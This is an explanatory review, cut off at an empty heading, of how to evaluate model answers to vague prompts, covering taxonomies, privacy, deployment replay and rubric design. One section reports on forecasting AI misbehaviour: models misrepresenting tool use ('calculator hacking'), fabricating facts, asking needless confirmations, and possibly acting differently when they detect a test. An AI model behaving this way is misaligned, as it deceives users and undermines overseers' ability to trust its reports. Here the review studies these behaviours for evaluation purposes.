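# Evaluating language model answers to under-specified user prompts

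## What under-specified prompts are and why answers to them are hard to grade

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, answer requests written in ordinary language. Developers, buyers and researchers compare them by having people or other models score their answers to a set of requests. This works well for a request like "What is the capital of France?", which has one correct answer. Many requests have no single correct answer because the user has left out who they are, what they want the answer for or what they would accept as a good one.

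Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, illustrate the difficulty with the question "Is coffee good for you?" One model might reply with coffee's benefits, such as antioxidants and mental alertness, while another spends most of its reply on caffeine and blood pressure. A rater who pictures a healthy office worker prefers the first reply and finds the second needlessly alarming, while a rater who pictures someone with hypertension prefers the second and may think the first unsafe. Both raters read carefully, know the same facts about coffee, and followed the same instructions, but they disagree because they imagined different people asking the question.

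Psychologists have long known that people can rationally make different choices from the same evidence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies their explanations to the rating of model answers: people define the problem differently, weigh the same considerations differently, or hold different beliefs about how the evidence arose. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces actual disagreements between raters to similar causes. In some cases, the prompt had two valid readings and each answer followed a different one. In others, the answers assumed different levels of user expertise. Some disagreements were less principled, with raters split over length, layout, or errors that one of them missed or minded less.

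### What counts as under-specified

An under-specified prompt leaves out information or requirements, so that several different answers could each be valid. The missing context consists of facts about the user, their purpose and their preferences. A prompt is under-specified only if this missing context could change the answer. A person who asks for the capital of France also omits their age and profession, but that prompt is not under-specified because the answer is Paris regardless.

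The idea comes from linguistics, where an under-specified expression is one that listeners can interpret only with help from the situation. Friends talking about football already know which league they mean. That shared knowledge is missing in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that usually comes with reference answers. The title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, comes from a real benchmark question whose reference answer is Manchester City. OpenAI's model GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong. But the question doesn't specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the year. England's second division is called the Championship, and Leicester City, unlike Manchester City, has played in it recently.

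Malaviya and colleagues sort requests into four under-specified types and add a closed-ended type for contrast. The last column gives each type's share of the 3,580 benchmark prompts they classified.

| Type | What characterises it | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks a fact that any useful answer needs | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible meaning | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
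| Subjective | Turns on opinion or personal values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Allows many different detailed answers | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | Calls for one short, specific answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |

Each type of under-specified prompt needs a different fix. Naming the league supplies most of what the incomplete example lacks. "Transformer" has only a few meanings (a neural network design, an electrical device, a film franchise), so an answer can cover them all in a few lines. No missing fact will settle who the greatest philosopher was, though the user could say how to judge greatness. The request about mRNA research may not need fixing.

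The gaps can also be sorted by what people add when they reword a question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, logged two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. When a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the study compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer itself. The sample is tiny and contains only questions that someone chose to rewrite, so 176 out of 203 can't be used to estimate how often people ask vague questions. The percentages are better evidence of what vague questions leave out.

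Application developers also write under-specified prompts. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel assistant whose standing instructions for every customer cover tone and forbid bookings but omit visas and weather, so a customer planning a week in China in July may get an itinerary that mentions neither. Someone who types a one-off question can read the answer and ask again, but a developer has to write a prompt that works for many people they will never meet.

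Models do fill many of these gaps without being told to. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, and in 41.1% of cases the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But when a model was replaced by a newer version, sharp drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An evaluator of such an application can work with its developer to list what it should do, but the user who typed the coffee question is usually no longer available to ask.

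### How common the problem is

The shares in the table come from 3,580 prompts in five datasets that researchers use to test language models. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models, supplied 2,500 of the prompts, so the figures mostly describe what its visitors typed. AlpacaEval supplied 645, ExpertQA 300, KIWI 78 and MTBench 57.

GPT-4o assigned the labels and could give a prompt more than one, so the five shares add up to about 142%. For example, "Best team in the league" counts as incomplete, subjective and closed-ended. The open-ended and closed-ended shares together exceed 100%, so at least 3.6% of the prompts carry both labels, even though the two sound like opposites. Some of these prompts may be requests with two parts, but others are probably labeling errors, so the shares are best treated as approximate.

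The 76% of prompts labelled open-ended in the table are not necessarily under-specified. The labelling instructions given to GPT-4o defined open-ended requests as those that need a detailed response and lack a single concise answer, and a request can meet that definition without missing any information. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" is open-ended, but a clear explanation for a general reader answers it as it stands. Knowing that the asker is a pharmacist would improve the answer, but a rater can judge it sensibly without that. A blog post by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) puts the 76% first in its answer to the question of how under-specified user queries are, which could lead readers to treat open-ended prompts as under-specified.

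Other figures from the same research give a better sense of scale. At most 20% of the prompts are labeled incomplete or ambiguous, which means a model has to guess what the question is. Malaviya and colleagues also asked three models whether context would help in answering each prompt, and all three answered yes for 1,881 of the 3,580 prompts (53%). That count includes prompts where context would help only slightly, but excludes those where the models disagreed. These results suggest that up to a fifth of the prompts are hard to answer without more information and that about half would get a more useful answer with it.

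Huang and colleagues looked for under-specified questions in factual question-answering benchmarks, where one might expect fewer of them. Their classifier, a small language model, flagged 15.9% of the questions sampled from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. These are rough estimates, because the classifier agreed with existing labels on only 71% of its main test set and with an expert's labels on 77% of a smaller one. It also seems to flag some questions for being difficult rather than vague. One flagged FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier's stated reason was that historians dispute the cause of death, but the person asking has not left anything out.

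### An older problem from search engines

Researchers who test search engines met this difficulty well before chat assistants existed. *Ambiguous requests* (Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson, 2007) pointed out that retrieval experiments had assumed each request stands for a single information need, although experience with search engines showed otherwise. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) gave the example of "UPS", which one person types to track a parcel, another to buy an uninterruptible power supply and a third to find the University of Puget Sound. Test designers at the time would have rejected such an ambiguous query, so their tests left out a problem that users still had. *An Effectiveness Measure for Ambiguous and Underspecified Queries* (Clarke, Kolla and Vechtomova, 2009) proposed a score meant to balance the complexity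 of real needs against the simplicity that a workable evaluation requires.

A public competition used such scores the same year. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff explain in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track* that the organisers took 50 real queries and wrote three to eight specific needs for each. The query "The current" could mean a radio programme or any of several local publications, and the organisers assumed that a person who wanted one would not want the others. They treated "Volvo" as under-specified, since someone looking for reviews of a car might also want a dealer. Assessors then judged each page separately against each need, and systems scored well for covering many needs without repetition.

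That solution works for a list of ten links, where the user can quickly skip a wrong guess, but it works badly for a single written answer. A reply to the coffee question that addressed every possible reader, including those who are pregnant or have trouble sleeping, would be long and would serve most of them poorly.

### The parts of an evaluation

To evaluate model answers, an evaluator runs a set of prompts through the models under test. Raters, who may be people or models, judge the answers against criteria for what a good answer does, and the evaluator combines their ratings into an aggregate score, such as an average. When nobody has written criteria for a vague prompt, each rater makes up criteria while rating, and readers can't tell this from the aggregate score.

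In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. These votes are usually combined into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. In rubric scoring, the evaluator first lists success criteria, each a single checkable condition such as "mentions that caffeine can raise blood pressure", and the rater marks which ones an answer meets. A pairwise vote doesn't record what the rater assumed about the coffee drinker. A rubric makes such assumptions visible because the evaluator had to decide that blood pressure belonged on the list, though that decision may still be wrong for most people who ask.

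A judge model is a language model used as a rater, for either method. It is fast and cheap, but its ratings need checking. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to compare a judge model's ratings with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can shift an evaluation towards what a machine can score easily and away from what the evaluator wanted to know.

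### Good answers and good measurements

Output quality is how well a model's answers serve the people who asked. Evaluation quality is how accurately and repeatably an evaluation measures output quality. A reported score depends on both. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons may write more useful answers, or it may write longer ones that these raters happened to like. Malaviya and colleagues found that giving raters context could change which of two models won, even when the answers stayed the same.

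*When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), a study of physics exercises written by AI, distinguishes the teaching value of an exercise from the reliability of its grading, and the distinction is worth copying. The study uses "reliable" only for the grading procedure, meaning that a judge model reproduces an expert's labels.

The two main components of evaluation quality are reliability and validity, which *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists among the criteria for good measurement, along with feasibility and usability. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated or the rater changes. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Ratings of answers to under-specified prompts can be reliable without being valid, because raters may agree only because they share a background.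 For example, if ten raters all picture a healthy adult asking about coffee, they may agree perfectly, and still agree a month later, but their score will be wrong about how well the model serves people with hypertension.

Three practical constraints limit how good an evaluation can be: reproducibility, privacy and cost. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the United States standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Part of the trouble is that a model's answers can vary between runs even with random sampling turned down to zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. Two companies that serve the same model may also run it with different settings. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider,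 the prompts and the scoring set-up, and to keep full logs of the answers and of any judge model's ratings.

Privacy makes evaluations harder to reproduce, because the most realistic prompts come from private conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test built on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed and only from users who allow such use. Outsiders cannot rerun that test on the same conversations. The 2009 search competition had a smaller version of this problem, and its organisers left out very rare queries because these might identify someone.

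Budgets limit how many prompts and raters an evaluator can use. Malaviya and colleagues paid human raters $1.75 per example, for seven minutes' work. They collected 2,700 ratings, which comes to about $4,700 at that rate, but covered only 100 examples for each of three pairs of models under three rating conditions. Judge models cost far less per rating, but the same budget has to pay for the human ratings needed to check them.

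## Collecting realistic prompts while protecting users' privacy

The most realistic vague prompts are in the private logs of chat services, where users ask for what they want and leave out whatever seems obvious to them. These logs also contain health worries, business plans and other people's names, so most evaluators can't see them, and those who can have to handle them carefully. Evaluators can instead use logs that users agreed to publish, prompts written by staff or experts, or prompts generated by a model.

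| Source of prompts | Realism | Privacy | Cost | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private production logs | Highest, if recent and lightly filtered | Highest risk | High to set up, low per extra prompt | No |
| Consented public logs | Real wording, but older and only from volunteers | Lower risk, though personal details can remain | Low | Yes |
| Staff or experts | Depends on the writer, often too complete | Little risk | High per prompt | Yes, if the evaluator publishes them |
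| Model-generated | Often too tidy without real examples to imitate | Little risk, unless private chats served as examples | Very low | Yes, if the evaluator publishes them |

Someone who writes a vague prompt on purpose has to decide what to leave out, which real users mostly don't do. Experts find it even harder to write realistic vague prompts because they know the vocabulary of their field. The researchers Wen and colleagues studied often left out a precise technical term that an expert would probably have supplied without thinking.

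The main public log used in the research below is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their de-identified chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses a sample of WildChat in which about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The prompts are in real users' words, but the mix of users and tasks is specific to one free service during that period.

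### Replaying past conversations with a new model

With replay, nobody has to invent prompts. The evaluator gives a new model the opening of a past conversation and scores the reply it generates. OpenAI published a detailed version, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 as a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

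1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. Remove account-linked identifiers and other identifying information automatically, before any use in the evaluation.
3. Drop the old model's reply and everything after it.
4. Have the new model write a reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
5. Grade the new reply with a judge model, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. A separate automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet.
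6. After release, run the same grading on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The team excluded business customers, employees, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Excluding attachments matters for vague prompts, because users often include a document with requests like "make this better".

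The judge model checked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concerned dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as fabricating facts or lying about tools. According to OpenAI, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were much larger. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the forecast from replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real traffic was 35.2.

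Behaviour often changes little between releases, so a median of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with a naive forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better for behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Over three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in harmful content. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that its earlier models had failed on, got 7 right.

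OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the published results use forecasts registered on 20 April 2026, after the release. The team had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the pipeline and registered the second set before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made replay look worse.

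To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, where the forecast should match the real rate. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live product, and fewer came from changes in what people asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anyone with access to logs can run this check before trusting a replay of a new model.

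When releasing models, OpenAI now reports the gap that appears when a model answers its own old conversations again. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a July release, gives a median gap of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. An evaluator who plans to carry out the sixth step should keep a working copy of the pipeline that made the forecast.

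Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests. However, the conventional tests included competition mathematics and coding tasks, and the model seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style wording. The comparison didn't include ordinary chat questions written by staff, which might be much harder to identify as tests.

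Replay is harder when a model uses tools as well as writing text, because nobody can restore every file and website to its earlier state. OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model mistook the simulated runs for real ones in 49.5% of paired comparisons when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date and a database of past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Without those aids, the rate was 11.6%. For GPT-5.6, it was 42%. OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

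All 20 categories are behaviors OpenAI wants to reduce, so they don't measure helpfulness. A model could avoid every one of them and still give bland, unhelpful answers. OpenAI notes that evaluators could apply the technique to any property of a model's replies, but its accuracy for fabricated facts doesn't carry over to usefulness.

One category, which OpenAI calls confirmation hacking, is relevant to vague prompts. It covers cases where the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. Replay predicted 22.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 17.6. Whether a question was needless depends on context that the judge model may not have. The replay also stops after one reply, so if a model responds to "Is coffee good for you?" by asking about the user's health, the replay can't show how it would use the answer. A simulated user could continue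 the conversation, but in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), simulated conversations averaged from 3.55 to 8.62 turns, depending on the set-up, compared with 4.31 for real ones.

### Repeating the test on public conversations

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could use the method by trying it on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65.

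That is enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two similar models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI's two accounts of this work give different average errors because they average over different things:

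| Account | Models | Categories | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | All tracked categories | 2.44 times (1.75 with recent private logs) |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5 series | Misaligned behaviour only | 2.5 times with the model's reasoning visible to the judge, 3.1 without |
| Sheahan and Carroll | Those three plus o3 and GPT-5 | Misaligned behaviour only | 3.6 times with the reasoning visible, 4.0 without |

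The rows on visible reasoning matter to outsiders, who usually see only a model's final answer. Without access to the reasoning, the judge model did modestly worse on average, but its error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

WildChat did worst on behaviours connected with agentic use, in which a model uses tools and carries out several steps by itself. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories in this group than for the rest. That figure seems inconsistent with their average of 3.6, since the six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours behind that average. A few extreme ratios in a plain average could produce the larger figure, but they don't explain it. It is safer to conclude only that old chat logs predict agentic failures badly.

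Public logs allow comparisons that private ones rule out. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the replies for any misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not have run this test on a competitor's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have been biased towards related models, but another team can run the same prompts with a different judge.

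### How many prompts it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure occurs at rate p and the evaluator tests n independent prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.003%, an evaluator who tests 100,000 prompts would see three failures on average and has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

By the same calculation, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure is about three divided by the failure's rate. An evaluator needs about 300 prompts for a failure that occurs in 1% of replies, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. Conversely, an evaluator who tests 300 prompts and sees no failures can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%.

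OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It sampled 200,000 messages for three of the four models. A failure that occurs at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, but 37% of such samples would contain no examples. A 95% chance of including at least one would require 600,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million of them has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

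Seeing a failure once is much easier than measuring its rate. Three failures in 100,000 replies are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.009%. For this reason, Williams and colleagues wanted at least ten examples before they would rely on their audit to detect a new behaviour, so their threshold was about 0.003% even with 700,000 conversations. At such low rates, the judge model's false alarms can also outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will produce ten false alarms in 100,000 replies, compared with three real failures.

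An evaluator can manage with fewer prompts by oversampling conversations where problems are likely and correcting for this afterwards. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a small model, Qwen 3 4B, shows rare harmful behaviours by using a less safe version in which they are common. Developers usually have such versions of their own models, but outsiders mostly don't.

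Measuring helpfulness requires far smaller samples, because unhelpful answers to vague prompts are not rare. With 400 prompts, an evaluator can estimate the share of helpful answers to within about five percentage points.

### Privacy measures and their limits

The first step is to get users' consent, though what they agree to varies. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to the release of their chats. OpenAI relied on broader permission from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Both kinds of consent change the sample. Someone with a heart condition may not mention it in a chat that strangers will read, so a public log probably contains fewer of the conversations in which context matters most. Users also can't consent for the relatives and colleagues whose details they type in.

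A prompt stripped of names, addresses and account numbers can still identify someone through a combination of age, village and rare illness. Removing details can also make a complete prompt look under-specified. If software deletes "Munich" from a question about tenancy law, the user seems not to have said where they live, and a rater may then mark a model down for failing to ask. Replacing "Munich" with another German city would keep most of the context.

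Some organisations publish only aggregate figures. OpenAI reported rates and statistical comparisons from its replays and released no conversations. Aggregate figures can still reveal information about individual conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that puts 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium. Readers can work out that exactly one was high, even if the report leaves that category out. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, which seems reasonable. The larger problem for an evaluation is that readers can't look at the prompts and judge whether the grading made sense.

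Automated summarising protects privacy more, since no person reads the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, now called Anthropic Insights. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and a short summary for each group. At both steps, the model has instructions to leave out private information. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. The team estimated a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

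The output describes what people ask about and how often, which an evaluator can use to check whether a test set has the right mix of topics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. That is at most about five conversations, so the figure is very rough.

Mistakes are hard to notice when researchers see only grouped answers. In a pilot that Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes, three outside research groups wrote questions for the system and received only the grouped answers. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which is less casual, and Anthropic discarded all the answers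 to one question because it suspected the wording was at fault. Anthropic warns in its guidance that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A model asked what each user left out would likewise always find something, so the question needs "nothing important" as a possible answer.

Researchers disagree about how well this approach protects people. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published summaries, and the team identified nobody. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a different threat, in which an outsider adds their own conversations to the pool. Using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats as targets, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost always right when they claimed to have found it.

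Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when a study was collecting data and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Their experiment doesn't show that the live system leaks, but the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out a leak, since its threat model covered only an outsider working from what Anthropic publishes. An evaluator should treat summaries of this kind as lower-risk data that still need care.

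Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A procedure has it if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person's conversation can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely, whatever else an attacker knows. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio because its summaries are free text. *Urania* (2025) avoids this problem by building summaries from keywords that many conversations share. This makes it less useful for studying under-specified prompts, because it has to suppress phrases that only a few people use, and odd phrasing is part of what makes real prompts hard to answer.

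The last option is to replace the conversations with newly written prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic staff on how they made Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. They looked at which topics came up, then hired people to write examples on those topics and generated others. They did this to improve the model, but an evaluator could build a test set the same way. The test set would cover the right topics but lose the users' wording. A summary such as "asks about the health effects of coffee" doesn't show whether the person typed four words or described their medication, and a writer working from it will probably produce a clear, complete question.

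### Keeping vague prompts in the sample

Evaluators usually filter logs for prompts that are difficult, well written or easy to grade, and each filter removes vague prompts. Filtering for difficulty favors long technical requests with many stated constraints. It excludes questions like "Is coffee good for you?", which isn't difficult in the usual sense because any model can produce a fluent answer. Filtering for quality drops fragments and prompts with typing errors. Dropping prompts on which raters disagree is worse still, since disagreement is often a sign of missing context.

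OpenAI built its "challenging" prompt set from cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns in its system card that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Prompt sets like this are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't be used to measure how well a model serves ordinary users.

It is better to draw a random sample first and label the prompts afterwards. Some cleaning is still necessary because WildChat contains large groups of near-identical prompts from automated programs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five prompts that share their first 100 characters. An evaluator of vague prompts should be careful with that rule. Prompts shorter than 100 characters count as duplicates only if they match completely, but hundreds of different people may have typed "write me a poem", and the rule would keep only five copies. Applying the cap only to long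 shared openings would remove most of the automated prompts and keep the popular short ones. Whichever rule the evaluator uses, they should record how many prompts they removed and why.

Evaluators who sample individual messages should keep the earlier part of each conversation, because a prompt like "Now make it shorter" looks vague by itself but is clear after the text it refers to. Drawing messages at random gives a conversation with twenty user messages twenty times the weight of a conversation with one. That suits an evaluator measuring the average reply, but one studying how models handle a first, context-free question should draw opening messages instead.

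A random sample may contain too few vague prompts to support reliable conclusions about them. In the datasets that Malaviya and colleagues labelled, at most 20% of prompts were incomplete or ambiguous. At 20%, an evaluator would need about 2,000 random prompts to get 400 of them. To reduce the number of prompts that need rating, the evaluator can label a large random sample, rate equal numbers of vague and other prompts from it, and weight the results by each group's real share. Suppose a model gives helpful answers to 60% of the vague prompts and 90% of the others. The plain average is 75%, but if vague prompts make up 20% of real use, the correct overall figure is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84%. The evaluator should also report the 60%, because the overall figure doesn't show how often the model fails people who ask vague questions.

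## Writing success criteria for what the user did not say

To report that a model gave helpful answers to 60% of vague prompts, an evaluator must first decide what a helpful answer contains. That is hard for a prompt like "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss in *RubricBench*. The user gives no interest rate and doesn't say whether they will deposit 120,000 once or every year. A single deposit grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and to about 519,000 at 5%. Depositing 120,000 at the end of every year, at 3%, produces about 5.7 million.

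### Choosing among acceptable responses

Depending on the prompt, any of five kinds of response can be acceptable, and a good answer may combine several of them.

| Response | For the savings question | Suits prompts where |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a stated assumption | "Assuming one deposit at 3% a year, about 291,000" | One reading is likely and the user can spot a wrong assumption |
| Cover the main readings | Totals for one deposit and for yearly deposits, at two or three rates | The readings are few and each takes a line or two |
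| Ask | "Is that a single deposit, and what rate do you get?" | A wrong guess is costly and the user probably knows the answer |
| Address the underlying goal | What the money will buy after 30 years of inflation | The literal answer would not get the user what they want |
| Decline to conclude | "Nobody can know what rates will be over 30 years" | No available information would settle the question |

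The choice depends mostly on the cost of a wrong guess and the cost of a question. Suppose the model's best guess about the missing context is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the user W and a question costs them Q, both in minutes of their time, and the user's reply supplies the missing fact with probability r. Guessing then costs (1 − p) × W on average. Asking costs Q, plus the cost of a wrong guess whenever the reply doesn't help. Asking is the better choice when

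Q < r × (1 − p) × W

For a holiday plan, suppose p is 0.7, r is 0.6, and a question takes one minute of the user's time. A wrong guess wastes five minutes, because the user has to read an unsuitable plan and ask again. The right-hand side is 0.9, so the model should draft the plan without asking. If the model is also going to book the flights, a wrong guess might waste five hours. The right-hand side rises to 54, and the model should ask. Nobody knows these values precisely, but a rough estimate is usually enough to see which side is larger.

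A wrong guess does less harm when the answer states the assumption, because a user who reads "assuming one deposit" can correct it at once. Stating the assumption is therefore a sensible default for low-stakes requests. It works less well when users can't tell whether the assumption is true. For example, "assuming you have no kidney problems" gives little protection to someone who has never had a kidney test.

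The value of r may be lower than evaluators expect. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses, where a human operator knew facts that the request left out. After an incorrect plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. Asking users directly would probably work better than waiting for them to object, but some will still answer badly.

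Models also ask about the wrong things. Zhou used optimisation software to work out which missing facts changed the best plan, and added similarly worded facts that did not affect it. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. A success criterion should therefore credit a question only if different answers would lead to different responses, as with "What's your budget?" when the user wants a holiday plan.

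An evaluator should decide which responses are acceptable before writing criteria, because a rubric can rule out good ones by accident. The human-written rubric for the savings question requires the model to ask for the missing information and to avoid any specific calculation from guessed figures. That seems too strict, because an answer that gave totals at 3% and 5%, labelled them as examples and then asked for the real rate would fail, even though it would help the user more than a bare question.

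### Finding requirements that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues collected unstated requirements in three ways, all of which an evaluator can copy. They had GPT-4o extract requirements from prompts that developers had published for similar tasks. They also asked it to brainstorm omissions that would frustrate users, such as a missing warning. For error analysis, they ran the published prompts on three small models, then had GPT-4o criticise the answers and propose requirements that would have prevented the mistakes.

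Error analysis supplied 41.7% of the final list of requirements, existing prompts 35% and brainstorming 23.3%. Some requirements were conditional, meaning they apply only in some cases, such as a visa reminder for foreign travel. These made up 40% of the whole list but only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts. Developers had written down the tone they wanted but mostly hadn't thought about special cases.

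An evaluator who does error analysis on the answers under test may write criteria that fit one of them. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write rubrics from the prompt alone. Evaluators can get the benefit of both methods by analysing errors on a separate set of prompts, preferably with models that are not part of the comparison. Yang and colleagues set aside 15% of their examples for error analysis.

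People who know the subject should then review the list. Yang and colleagues gave each task's candidate requirements to three reviewers, who could each pick up to ten, and kept any requirement that at least one reviewer chose, which is a low bar. As worded, their travel list requires every answer to include a section of safety guidelines for solo travellers, even an answer for a family of five. Zhang and colleagues were stricter. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on.

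Keeping only the criteria that annotators agree on can remove important ones when a prompt is vague. If only one of two annotators thinks of people with high blood pressure when reading "Is coffee good for you?", a consensus rule may delete the criterion that matters most to those users. It would be better to keep the criterion but narrow it, for example to "mentions that people with high blood pressure may need to limit caffeine".

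To keep each criterion checkable, Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid subjective requirements, such as "The output should be interesting", and requirements that combine two tests, such as giving examples in fewer than 280 characters.

### A rubric for one travel request

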